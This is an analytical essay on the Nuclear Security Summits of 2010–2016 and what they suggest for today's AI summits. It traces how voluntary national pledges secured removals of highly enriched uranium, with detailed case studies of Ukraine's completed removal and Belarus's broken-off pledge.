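# The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010–2016 as a precedent for AI summits

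## The four summits and the problem they addressed

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings at which the leaders of about fifty states discussed how to keep terrorists from obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb. President Barack Obama proposed the first in a speech in Prague in April 2009 and hosted it in Washington a year later. South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the next two, in 2012 and 2014, and the last took place in Washington in 2016. Leaders agreed on general statements rather than a treaty, and states then announced their own commitments, alone or in groups. In 2016 the participants chose to end the series and left the work to existing institutions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

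Governments now hold a similar series of summits on artificial intelligence, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with further meetings announced. Their first subject was frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. Like the nuclear summits, they bring together leaders or ministers outside any treaty and rely on voluntary pledges. Whether the nuclear series is a useful precedent depends on which of its results came from the summit form, rather than from programmes that would have run anyway, and which of those could recur with AI.

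### Why the material is the bottleneck

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. It differs from safety, which concerns accidents, and from safeguards, the IAEA's checks that a state does not divert civilian material to weapons. A research reactor can run safely, pass every safeguards inspection and still leave its fuel poorly protected against theft.

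A nuclear bomb can be made from highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, which together are called weapons-usable material. Natural uranium contains less than one percent U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent U-235 or more, and the more enriched grades are the easiest material to make into a crude bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and becomes usable in a weapon once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel.

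Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large, expensive and technically demanding industry, so terrorist groups are generally thought unable to do it. Building the rest of the bomb is easier. Laura Holgate, a former US sherpa (the senior official who prepares a summit for a leader), gives the reasoning in an essay in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). An army wants a weapon that is small, reliable and safe to handle, but a terrorist group could use a big, simple device in a truck or a small boat, and enough design information for that is public.

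A US expert committee was more cautious about the last step, judging in the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) that an improvised device would be unreliable, with an unpredictable yield, and might go off by accident. It still ranked the obstacles in the same order as Holgate, with acquiring enough fissile material as the most significant. A detonation in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

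A group that cannot make the material has to steal it, buy it or receive it from a state, so prevention depends on controlling the stocks that already exist. Those stocks are large, but states can count, guard and relocate them. They can also dilute HEU into ordinary reactor fuel, which nobody can use in a bomb without an enrichment plant. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts the world total at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them. States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of HEU, and they own about 47 tonnes of plutonium, nearly all of it Japan's.

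The civilian part of the problem dates from the cold war, when the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors that ran on HEU to universities and research centres, many of them in client states. By the early 1990s more than fifty states held over a kilogram of weapons-usable material, according to Loukianova's 2015 overview, *Improving Nuclear Security*. She also cites an IAEA database with sixteen confirmed cases of HEU or plutonium in illegal possession between 1993 and 2013. That is a small number, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear device, so the case for alarm rests on the size of the possible harm and on known intent. As evidence of intent, the National Academies cite al-Qaeda's efforts to steal material and recruit scientists.

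Radioactive sources, such as the cobalt and caesium in hospital and industrial equipment, pose a separate and lesser danger. They cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a "dirty bomb" could scatter them over several city blocks. More than 150 countries have such sources.

### Why each state guarded its own

Governments treated the protection of this material as a sovereign matter. According to Holgate, other states generally regarded the five recognised nuclear-weapon states as responsible stewards of their material. States also had reason to keep their security arrangements secret, because details about fences, guards and alarms that they shared with foreigners could reach thieves.

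Loukianova contrasts nuclear security with nuclear safety. Governments came to agree on what an accident at a nuclear power plant could do to people and the environment, and common mandates and industry standards followed, meant to prevent another Chernobyl. Governments were much slower to agree about the theft of nuclear material, and some held that the duty to secure it fell mainly on the handful of countries with military stocks.

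The law left the same gap. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, concluded in 1979, covered civilian material only during international transport. The retired ambassador Kees Nederlof recounts in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that its negotiators discussed protection inside states but could not agree on it. A 2005 amendment extended the duty to domestic use, storage and transport, but too few states had ratified it to bring it into force by the time the summits began. Kile points out in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* that even the amended text lacks specific standards for how a state should protect its material. The IAEA issued detailed but voluntary guidance and sent review teams only to states that asked for them.

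So a state could be legally required to have a protection system while nobody outside the state had the authority to check whether the system was effective. As late as 2018, Holgate wrote that there were no binding international rules or inspections to verify effective nuclear security.

### What governments had tried before 2010

After the Soviet Union collapsed, it was no longer safe to assume that states would look after their nuclear weapons and material responsibly. Three new countries, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had nuclear weapons on their territory, and Western governments worried about what might leak out of the former Soviet nuclear complex. The United States responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a group of programmes championed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American and local staff removed and consolidated nuclear material, improved storage and accounting,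 installed equipment and trained personnel. The programmes helped all three countries give up the weapons, which left Russia as the only Soviet successor state with nuclear weapons.

Under a separate purchase agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from weapons into fuel for American power reactors. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* equates that amount with about 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms per warhead. At that rate, the 4 tonnes of HEU now in states without nuclear weapons would be enough for about 160 warheads, though a crude device would probably need more material than a military one.

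National leaders first discussed the subject as a group in Moscow on 19 and 20 April 1996. (Holgate's essay dates the meeting to 1997.) The G7 countries and Russia, then known together as the P-8, took part. Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Jacques Chirac co-chaired the meeting, according to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament. The tenth anniversary of Chernobyl was days away, and more than half of the G7's *Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996) concerns reactor safety, liability, energy markets and waste.

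The leaders reaffirmed "the fundamental responsibility of nations" for the security of the nuclear material they possessed and urged all states to ratify the 1979 Convention. They also released the G7's *Programme for Preventing and Combatting Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Material* (1996), which already mentions terrorist groups as possible users of smuggled material. The only deadline in the declaration's ten paragraphs on nuclear material was for a meeting of experts in France by the end of the year. The Moscow meeting differed most from the later summits in that no leader promised in those paragraphs to clear a particular site or give up a particular stock.

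After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the effort expanded beyond the former Soviet Union to cover weapons-usable material anywhere. The G8 set up the Global Partnership in 2002 to coordinate funding for threat reduction. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every member state to have domestic controls against trafficking in nuclear material. A convention on the suppression of nuclear terrorism opened for signature in 2005, the same year that states amended the older Convention. In 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, through which states share experience and build their own capacities.

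The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which the US Department of Energy ran from 2004, is the programme that matters most in judging the summits. Its staff shipped civilian HEU out of other countries and helped to convert or shut down reactors that used it. Loukianova calls it the "muscle" behind Obama's plans. She reports that sixteen countries and Taiwan eliminated all their weapons-usable material through this and other programmes between 1992 and 2009, before the first summit. A removal after 2010 is therefore weak evidence on its own that a summit caused it. Holgate thinks the existing programmes lacked political will at the highest level for the hard and sometimes expensive cases, such as closing a facility or giving up an established technology.

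### The four meetings

In Prague, Obama set the aim of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit to start the work. Holgate describes two goals for the series, which were to strengthen the organisations already active in the field and to make each participant arrive with a specific commitment.

| Place | Dates | Host leader | States and organisations | Main new element |
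|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | Barack Obama | 47 states, 3 organisations | Communiqué, Work Plan and first national pledges |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | Lee Myung-bak | 53 states, 4 organisations | Joint pledges by groups of states; radioactive sources on the agenda |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | Mark Rutte | 53 states, 4 organisations | Joint pledge to meet the intent of IAEA security guidance |
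| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | Barack Obama | 52 states, 4 organisations | Action plans for five existing institutions; Contact Group of senior officials |

Heads of state or government represented 38 of the 47 states in 2010, by the Arms Control Association's count, and 35 of 52 in 2016, by Kile's. Russia did not attend in 2016. The United Nations, the European Union and the IAEA took part in 2010, and Interpol joined them in Seoul. The Korean hosts also added six states: Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania.

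The agenda changed with the hosts and with events. South Korea had no weapons-usable material and wanted the summit to deal with radioactive sources. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had made governments think about what saboteurs could do to a power plant, so the Seoul meeting also discussed the overlap between safety and security. In The Hague, the leaders practiced responding to a radioactive device.

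Each summit lasted two days, but negotiators called sherpas and their deputies, the sous-sherpas, spent far longer settling the texts in advance. For the summit in The Hague, this work began with a session in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months before the leaders arrived, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page.

### Communiqué, national pledge, joint pledge

The communiqué is the statement that all participants adopt by consensus. Since any participant could hold it up, it stayed general and full of qualifications. The White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) encouraged converting reactors away from HEU only "where technically and economically feasible", and described the whole enterprise as voluntary. Negotiators in 2010 found it especially hard to agree on how nuclear security related to disarmament and the other aims of the Non-Proliferation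 Treaty, and on whether the text should mention material in weapons.

The 2010 summit also issued a longer list of practical steps. The White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* describes the list as a "political commitment" that states would carry out voluntarily. After the Seoul summit, President Lee acknowledged that its communiqué was not legally binding either, as the Arms Control Association reported in *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges*.

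A national pledge, which the summits called a "house gift", is a specific action that one state voluntarily promises to take. Because no other state has to agree to it, it can be far more concrete than the communiqué. In 2010 Ukraine promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium, and Norway promised $3.3 million over four years for the IAEA's nuclear security fund. The Arms Control Association counts 67 such pledges from 30 countries at that first summit, while the official Nuclear Security Summit website counts more than 70 from 32, so the total depends on what is counted as a pledge. At later summits states reported on their progress, and all 53 participants made at least one national pledge during the series.

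A joint pledge, or "gift basket", is a statement by some of the participants that commits them to more than the communiqué does. States introduced joint pledges in Seoul, where they made thirteen. In one, nineteen states promised to strengthen their capacity to counter nuclear smuggling, including through new laws by the 2014 summit. In another, Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States agreed to work on a dense low-enriched fuel that could replace HEU in research reactors. States made fourteen joint pledges in 2014. For 2016, Kile counts 18 and the Arms Control Association counts 21.

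States that wanted to go further could do so through joint statements without waiting for reluctant states, which took on no new commitment. Some groups later asked the IAEA to publish their statement as an information circular (INFCIRC) so that countries outside the summits could subscribe to it.

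## The 2010 Washington summit: how a president's backing produced pledges

Many of the national pledges that leaders announced in Washington in April 2010 began as specific requests that American officials had spent months making to other governments. Foreign leaders wanted to meet the US president, and the summit invitation gave these officials a way to get decisions that had stalled at lower levels of government.

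### From the Prague speech to the summit

In the Prague speech on 5 April 2009, Obama called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security". To meet his four-year goal, he promised new standards, closer work with Russia, new partnerships and a summit within a year.

The four-year target came from outside government. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) traces it to a 2006 report by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, published by Harvard University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation. Obama adopted a version of it as a candidate in July 2008, when he promised to secure all loose nuclear material during his first term.

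The summit was a campaign idea too. Laura Holgate, one of about 200 people who advised the campaign on non-proliferation, later found a memo about the summit among her notes. The first draft proposed a meeting of only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Holgate told Suzuki in March 2018 that a later draft added "other interested countries" and that she did not know who made the change (*Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*).

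Beyond the speech, the White House had planned very little. Gary Samore, Obama's coordinator for arms control and weapons of mass destruction, became the American sherpa and recruited Holgate as his sous-sherpa. When she started work in the summer of 2009, she received a folder containing a couple of sheets of paper. She and a few experts from other agencies had eight or nine months to organize a meeting of heads of government. She writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that they began by asking what results would justify bringing together "presidents, prime ministers, and kings".

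The team decided to work outside the United Nations and the IAEA so it could design its own procedure and keep the group fairly small. It then had to reassure diplomats who feared a summit would compete with the existing bodies. Holgate's colleagues briefed the embassies in Washington and explained the plan at meetings of the IAEA and the Global Partnership.

The preparatory meetings took place at two levels. The sherpas spent much of their time on logistics such as the order of speakers, the size of delegations and the seating. Holgate and the other sous-sherpas worked on the text of the communiqué and the national pledges, and heard briefings meant to give them a common understanding of the threat. More junior officials, whom participants called yaks, helped them.

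### Known remedies and missing decisions

Holgate thought governments already knew how to improve nuclear security and lacked only the political will. The record before 2010 supports the first claim. According to Tobey, by the end of 2008 American programmes had converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries to low-enriched fuel and moved nearly two tonnes of weapons-usable material to secure storage. They had also finished security upgrades at 148 Russian nuclear sites. Tobey had been a senior official at the US agency responsible for much of this work.

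As evidence for the second part, he notes that many conversions, removals and security improvements were already in preparation before the first summit but lacked final approval, mainly for bureaucratic reasons. A leader could settle such a case quickly.

Still, a summit was an odd choice for a technical subject. Heads of government seldom know the details. Tobey recalls that a British official at the 1945 Yalta conference complained in private that the "Great Men" had to be educated. If leaders fail to agree, lower-level officials can also find it harder to try again. Staff therefore usually bring leaders in to sign a finished deal or break a deadlock. The White House chose a summit because it could bring results within months, while a treaty or a revision of international standards could take years.

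A state that guards its uranium better becomes somewhat safer even if no other state follows, and the cost is small compared with the rest of its nuclear spending. Tobey thinks this explains why voluntary pledges worked at all. In arms control, trade or carbon emissions, a state that acts alone can lose ground to its rivals, so governments tend to wait for each other. On nuclear security, the Americans could approach each government separately and ask for something already in its interest.

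### How officials obtained a pledge

First, foreign leaders had to attend. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed, confidence that the US president would do the right thing in world affairs rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009. In half of those countries, more than 70 percent of people had such confidence. Foreign leaders wanted to appear beside Obama, and to do so they had to discuss nuclear security.

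A leader who had agreed to come then needed something to announce. Holgate told Suzuki that leaders do not want to arrive at such a meeting "either ignorant or empty-handed". Samore told Tobey that the summits' main value was as an "action forcing event".

To decide what each country on the list should announce, officials in Washington asked which single action would contribute most to nuclear security. For some it was ratifying a treaty or giving money to the IAEA, and for many it was dealing with their own nuclear material. The officials drew up a separate wish list for each country. American embassies presented the requests to their host governments, and senior officials called their counterparts to offer technical help or encouragement. The offer of help mattered because a government with no experience of packing and shipping reactor fuel could promise to give it up and rely on American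 specialists to remove it.

The United States made promises as well. It invited the IAEA to review security at a government research reactor in Maryland that ran on HEU, the first such review it had requested. Holgate wanted to show that reviews were normal for rich countries with mature nuclear programmes, and that asking for one did not mean a country needed help.

Inside each government, the sherpa had to turn the request into a decision. Holgate's article describes sherpas as officials senior enough to speak for their leader and to make ministries deliver what the leader had promised. An energy ministry that had delayed a reactor conversion could no longer treat it as routine once the prime minister planned to announce it. Anne Harrington, a senior US nuclear security official, noticed that ministers and their staff also learned about the subject, because the leader's briefings passed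 through every level of the bureaucracy.

The last step was to set a date for the next summit. Young wrote after the Washington meeting that its arrangements for review "effectively create a deadline for progress" by 2012. How states would report was still undecided then. In October 2010 Holgate met experts and diplomats to discuss how states should carry out and report on their promises, according to the EastWest Institute's *Building on the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010). SLDinfo's *Nuclear Security Summits under Review* (2012) records that the states that had attended the Washington summit submitted national progress reports in Seoul.

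However, each government wrote its own report. BASIC (2016), a London think tank, relays the criticism that the voluntary commitments had no standard format, reporting structure or means of verification. Leaders therefore risked embarrassment mainly over promises that others could see them break. Other governments would know whether a country had shipped out its last HEU as promised, but a country could much more easily claim to have kept a promise to improve training.

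Deadlines also worked less well when no single leader was responsible for meeting them. The Seoul communiqué set targets of late 2013 for voluntary action to reduce HEU and 2014 for bringing the amended Convention into force. According to Loukianova, neither target had been fully met by 2015, although states had by then carried out most of their own 2010 pledges.

### What the summit added, and where it failed

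Five days before the leaders met, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2010) suggested in *President Obama's Nuclear Summit* that observers judge the summit by counting the specific actions states had taken to prepare for it and any clear commitments to act by a fixed date. This is a better measure than the communiqué, but it cannot show which actions states would have taken anyway.

In 2011, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations said it would be an overstatement to credit the summit alone for the actions that followed, but that they would almost certainly not all have happened without it. The mission had an obvious interest in crediting the summit, but its claim fits Tobey's account of projects that were ready and waiting for approval. The summit probably contributed most by getting such projects approved sooner, and in some cases by getting them approved at all.

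The method failed most clearly in South Africa. The country holds hundreds of kilograms of HEU from its abandoned weapons programme at Pelindaba, a site that armed attackers broke into in 2007. President Jacob Zuma attended the Washington summit, and American officials worked hard to persuade his government to give up the material. They tried presenting the removal as a commercial deal because South Africa objected to security as the justification.

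The South Africans replied that the HEU was already under IAEA safeguards, which do not protect it from thieves. Holgate recalls Zuma saying at one of the summits that his country would keep its HEU until all the HEU in the world was under safeguards. She attributes the failure to his government's doubts about the terrorist threat and its poor relations with the United States. South Africa received the same invitation and the same kinds of offer as other states, but its president was willing to attend without making the pledge Washington most wanted.

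### How later hosts varied the format

The 2010 summit had 47 heads of delegation. If each had spoken for ten minutes, the speeches alone would have taken about eight hours, so the organisers needed another way for leaders to discuss a subject that few of them knew.

At the 2014 summit in The Hague, the Dutch hosts had leaders work through an imagined radiological incident and discuss how they would coordinate their response. Prepared speeches were of little use for this, so each leader had to understand the problem well enough to discuss it. The organisers repeated the format in Washington in 2016. Tobey writes that such a discussion was unprecedented at that level and proved highly successful despite early misgivings.

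Both hosts brought in people from outside government. South Korea supported separate summits for the nuclear industry and for civil society. Industry's involvement mattered because private companies own many nuclear facilities and much of the material. The Netherlands also had representatives of both groups brief the sherpas while governments were still negotiating. It pressed for attention to plutonium, and the 2014 communiqué encouraged states to keep their stocks of separated plutonium to a minimum, consistent with national requirements.

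These changes gave other governments a larger role. In her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate lists South Korea, the Netherlands, Australia, Morocco, Spain, Hungary, Jordan, Norway and Canada among the countries that took on parts of the agenda and put time and political resources into them.

Many governments nevertheless still saw the series as an American project. *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS two years after the last meeting, reports that the United States first offered the second summit to Russia, but nothing came of the offer. The paper argues that the hosts of 2012 and 2014 should have had more autonomy, and that more effort to find leaders outside the traditional US allies would have helped. Those hosts, South Korea and the Netherlands, are both American allies, so their role spread the work but did little to dissociate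 nuclear security from the United States.

The decision to hold a fourth summit shows how much control the United States had. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch sherpa, doubted how much even a third meeting could achieve and argued that the Hague summit should be the last, according to the Asan Institute's *Nuclear Security Summit*. Preparations went ahead on that assumption until Obama announced in Berlin in June 2013 that the United States would host another summit in 2016.

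### Dependence on one president

"We really papered over the lack of a common threat perception," Holgate later told Suzuki. She thought most countries did not believe that nuclear terrorism was a real danger to them, and went along because they wanted to meet Obama and did not want to be left out. This complicates her own diagnosis. The summits gave leaders a reason to take decisions they had put off, but the reason was often their relationship with the American president, which would not last beyond his term.

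CSIS reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with diplomats. States that had shown little interest in nuclear security arrived with pledges and lined up for photographs with Obama. Because states cooperated to keep good relations with Washington, those on bad terms with it had a reason to refuse. The most serious case was Russia, which stayed away in 2016. Iran and Cuba, which had long disputes with the United States, also criticised the summits. Several states wanted stronger language on disarmament in the Seoul communiqué, and the sherpas could not agree on the text until the last days before the leaders met.

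The removal of HEU is permanent, however, even if a leader agrees to it for the sake of a photograph. Dependence on Obama did more damage to work that had to continue year after year. By 2018, Holgate found that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

American negotiators wanted the 2016 communiqué to state that heads of government bear a responsibility for nuclear security that they cannot delegate, just as the chief executive of a company that holds nuclear material does. Other governments would not accept this, and the final text includes only the sentence "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

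Even Obama's support weakened when it came to funding. A few weeks before the last summit, he proposed a budget that cut nuclear security cooperation by 24 percent from the previous year's appropriation. His administration explained that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended. Tobey objects that 74 civilian research reactors still ran on HEU and that conversions had fallen from 18 in one five-year period to 9 in the next, which ended in 2014. He grants that more reactors had closed and that some remaining conversions were technically difficult. The figures still suggest that summits could not speed up conversions when the engineering was not ready.

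Meanwhile, the meetings became routine. A week before the leaders went to The Hague, a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations thanked the audience for coming to hear about a "rather nerdy" subject when the war in Ukraine and a missing airliner could easily draw attention away from it. Werner Bauwens, the Belgian sherpa, who prepared four summits for four different Belgian leaders, compared the mood to that of tourists who lose their drive once they have seen a place.

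The four-year deadline Obama had set in Prague expired in April 2013. Belgium had taken part in every summit, but its nuclear facilities, some of which held highly enriched uranium (HEU), had no armed guards until the government moved to post them after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris.

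## Ukraine's highly enriched uranium: one pledge from promise to removal

At the 2010 Washington summit, President Viktor Yanukovych pledged that Ukraine would give up all its HEU by the next summit. The last trainload crossed the Russian border on 25 March 2012, the day before leaders met in Seoul. American officials had wanted this uranium out of Ukraine for more than ten years. They already had a removal programme and the money for it, but had not been able to get Kyiv to agree.

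### Why earlier attempts failed

The uranium came from Soviet research programmes and was held at institutes in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol. In the mid-1990s, Ukraine itself asked about removing it. Potter and Nurick's July 2008 study, *The Hard Cases*, reports that Washington was not keen. American agencies had just fought with each other over a similar operation, which removed 581 kilograms of HEU from Kazakhstan in 1994.

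By the time the United States wanted the uranium removed, Ukraine wanted to keep it. Most of the resistance concerned the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, which held up to 75 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The institute's scientists rarely used it, but several Ukrainians told Potter and Nurick's colleagues that it gave the institute a special status, which made it harder for the government to cut off the electricity over unpaid bills. The uranium also attracted foreign money. In 2004 the Security Service, three ministries and the Academy of Sciences reviewed the issue and agreed that Ukraine needed the Kharkiv uranium and should keep it.

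The United States reportedly offered to spend $4 million on a critical assembly, a small experimental reactor, that would run on low-enriched uranium. One member of the institute's staff called the project a "fantasy" and argued it would do little good without a larger plan for civilian research. People in Kharkiv also remembered 1998, when Ukraine withdrew from work on Iran's Bushehr reactor at Washington's request. The Americans had promised the region aid and investment, which many residents believed never came close to replacing the lost contracts and jobs. Officials in Kyiv, meanwhile, saw no reason to send uranium that was under IAEA safeguards to Russia, which had its own history of poor protection and smuggling.

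Potter and Nurick thought American officials had treated a political problem as a technical one. The Department of Energy had dealt with the easy countries first. Neither the US president nor the secretary of state had ever raised the uranium with Viktor Yushchenko, then Ukraine's president, and messages through the American ambassador had not worked. Potter and Nurick recommended a larger compensation package and a direct approach from the top of the US government. They published this nine months before Obama's Prague speech, when they could not have known that the uranium would be removed.

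### The bargain of April 2010

Yanukovych took office in February 2010, two months before the summit. Pomper (2016), in *Nuclear Materials*, writes that the United States removed the last obstacles by making Ukraine's participation in the summits conditional on action. He gives no source for the condition, but the United States set the same condition for Belarus that spring.

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council approved the removal of all HEU on 6 April 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). Six days later Presidents Obama and Yanukovych met and announced the decision. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Yanukovych*, Ukraine pledged to get rid of all its HEU by the next summit and to remove "a substantial part" that year. The United States promised technical and financial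 help. Obama also reconfirmed the security assurances Ukraine received in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory.

Yanukovych wanted American help with another Soviet legacy, the solid-fuel engines of old intercontinental missiles. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine gives up uranium but needs assistance* reported that his energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, expected a new research facility in Kharkiv and said foreign partners would pay to move and reprocess the old nuclear fuel and would supply the new fuel.

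Ukraine's opposition criticized the pledge. Yulia Tymoshenko, who had just lost the presidential election, argued that "a country that has HEU has more weight in international relations" and promised a bill to ban its export. The bill was unlikely to pass because the governing coalition had a strong majority. The far-right leader Oleh Tyahnybok called the decision treason because it ended any chance of Ukraine becoming a nuclear power again. These reactions appear in the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Opposition Slams Yanukovych for Promising to Renounce Highly Enriched Uranium*, which also mistakenly lists $250 million for the Chornobyl site among the things Washington offered in return. In the joint statement, that figure refers to money the United States had already contributed.

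The two governments did not put the terms into a formal memorandum until 26 September 2011, six months before the deadline. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) puts the expected American assistance at more than $60 million, about fifteen times the earlier offer to Kharkiv. The assistance covered reactor conversions and a neutron source, which could be used for research and to make medical isotopes without HEU.

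### Six shipments

The removal took six operations over two years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012) gives the quantities for 2010 and a combined 128 kilograms for the last two shipments, from Kharkiv and Kyiv. News reports give the separate amounts, with RIA Novosti's *All Ukrainian Uranium to be Removed by Sunday* (2012) covering Kharkiv and The Moscow Times' *Last Enriched Uranium Rumbles Out of Ukraine* (2012) covering Kyiv.

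| Date | Site | HEU removed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Kyiv | 56 kg, spent fuel |
| Late December 2010 | Kharkiv | 16 kg, fresh |
| Late December 2010 | Sevastopol | 25 kg, fresh |
| Late December 2010 | Kyiv | 10 kg, fresh |
| March 2012 | Kharkiv | 109 kg |
| March 2012 | Kyiv | 19 kg, spent fuel |

The rows add up to 235 kilograms, but the official total is 234, presumably because of rounding. Fresh fuel is fuel that has not yet been in a reactor. All of the uranium went to Russia, which had agreed to take it back. The plan was to dilute the fresh material from 2010 into low-enriched uranium.

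The December operation shows how much work a single line in a pledge could involve. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that ran the removals, needed five flights in two weeks. Two brought the institutes low-enriched replacement fuel, and three took the HEU out, according to the NNSA. Ice storms delayed the work for days. Andrew Bieniawski, who directed the programme, told CBS News that it might have been his agency's most complicated operation in recent years.

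The quantities also differ sharply from what Ukraine had announced. In April 2010 Yanukovych spoke of nearly 90 kilograms, but 107 kilograms left that year alone. No official seems to have explained the gap, but the site estimates suggest a reason. The reported figures for the three institutes total 87 kilograms, so they probably omit most of the 75 kilograms of spent fuel from Kyiv. The 68 kilograms reported for Kharkiv probably also left out 30 to 40 kilograms of less enriched scrap that outside experts believed the institute held. Ukraine had promised to remove all of its highly enriched uranium, and the Americans held it to that promise. A promise to remove 90 kilograms would have left most of the uranium in place.

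PR Newswire's *Ukraine Completely Removes Highly Enriched Uranium* (2012) records that Ukraine's foreign ministry declared the removal complete on 22 March 2012. However, the last 19 kilograms were still in the country. This material left by rail from a depot outside Kyiv. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012) gives 25 March as the date it crossed the border, citing Bieniawski. Two days later, Obama thanked Yanukovych in person in Seoul.

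### How much the summit added

Some of this uranium would probably have left without the summit. Ukraine had converted the Kyiv reactor to low-enriched fuel in 2008 and 2009 with American help. By mid-2008, Potter and Nurick had heard of an agreement in principle to remove at least the spent HEU from Kyiv and Sevastopol. The first trainload of spent fuel left Kyiv only a month after the summit, and officials could hardly have arranged the whole shipment in that time.

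Kharkiv is a different case. It held 125 of the 234 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in 2008 no agreement covered any of it. Two years later, a Ukrainian president who was about to meet Obama overrode the position that five government bodies had adopted in 2004. This is close to what Potter and Nurick had said would be needed. Obama told reporters that Ukraine took the step "in part because of this conference," according to the Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security*.

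By then, Ukraine also had a president, Yanukovych, who wanted better relations with Moscow than Yushchenko had, which must have made it easier to send the uranium to Russia. The American offer had also grown far beyond $4 million. No one can know how Kyiv would have answered the larger offer without a summit, though the American president's personal interest probably helped officials to make it. Volodymyr Saprykin, an energy expert in Kyiv, saw the pledge as the logical result of years of work between the two countries.

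The timing shows that the deadline had a separate effect. Ploughshares Fund's *Ukraine agrees to give up stockpile* reports Potter's observation that Ukraine had made a tentative move toward giving up the uranium in 2008 but never followed through. In 2010 it had a date on which its president would meet Obama again, in front of some fifty other leaders. The two shipments of March 2012 removed more than half of the uranium. Without the Seoul summit, Ukraine might well have kept that uranium until the neutron source was ready, since the institute had good reason to distrust American promises. Instead, it gave up the uranium first, and the two governments announced that construction of the source was complete only in March 2014, in the White House's *Joint Statement United States and Ukraine* (2014).

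### If the uranium had still been there in 2014

That announcement came the same month Russia annexed Crimea. Until December 2010, 25 kilograms of fresh HEU had been in Sevastopol, in Crimea. Another 125 kilograms had been in Kharkiv, close to the Russian border.

Nobody can know what would have happened to this material had it stayed in Ukraine. Russia would presumably have taken the Sevastopol stock along with the city. That would have added almost nothing to the Russian arsenal, but it would have started a dispute over who was accountable to the IAEA for the uranium. In Kharkiv, guards and managers might have had to protect bomb material during unrest. Pomper suggests that the uranium might also have given leaders in Kyiv "a nuclear weapons option". They would still have had to design and build a weapon, probably under IAEA inspection and against the wishes of the Western governments whose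 help they needed. Even so, suspicion that they might try could have made the crisis more dangerous.

These facts are less reassuring from Ukraine's point of view. In 2010 the country sent its uranium to Russia and received a renewed promise that the Budapest assurances remained in effect, but Russia broke them four years later. The removal lowered the risk of theft but did nothing to protect Ukraine from Russia. Tyahnybok's complaint that Ukraine was giving away a possible security guarantee came from the political fringe, but a government considering a similar request today could reasonably raise the same concern.

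### Belarus: the same promise, broken off

Belarus also had Soviet HEU, at the Sosny research centre near Minsk. Potter and Nurick put the stock at at least 170 kilograms, about 40 of them weapon-grade. In 2003 President Alexander Lukashenko reportedly called it a national treasure that Belarus would never part with.

The United States considered inviting Belarus to the 2010 summit if it agreed to eliminate the uranium, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Belarus refused and was not invited. "We are not a banana republic," Lukashenko told reporters the day after the summit.

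He had changed course by 1 December, when his foreign minister and Hillary Clinton announced at a meeting in Kazakhstan that Belarus would give up all its HEU by the Seoul summit, with American technical and financial help. Golan-Vilella's *Belarus Agrees to Give Up HEU Stockpile* reports that, according to the White House, South Korea would invite Belarus to the summit "contingent upon the completion" of the removal. Belarus had already shipped 85 kilograms to Russia in two secret operations.

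Those 85 kilograms match a deal older than the summits. In late 2007 Belarusian scientists had reportedly accepted a plan to dispose of the fuel from Pamir, an abandoned mobile reactor. Potter and Nurick list 44 kilograms of fresh Pamir fuel and 41 kilograms of spent fuel, a total of 85. An American spokesman confirmed that the two shipments had taken several years to plan. So Belarus carried out what technical officials had been negotiating since before the summits. It failed to keep its promise for Seoul, which covered the rest of the stock, probably more than 100 kilograms.

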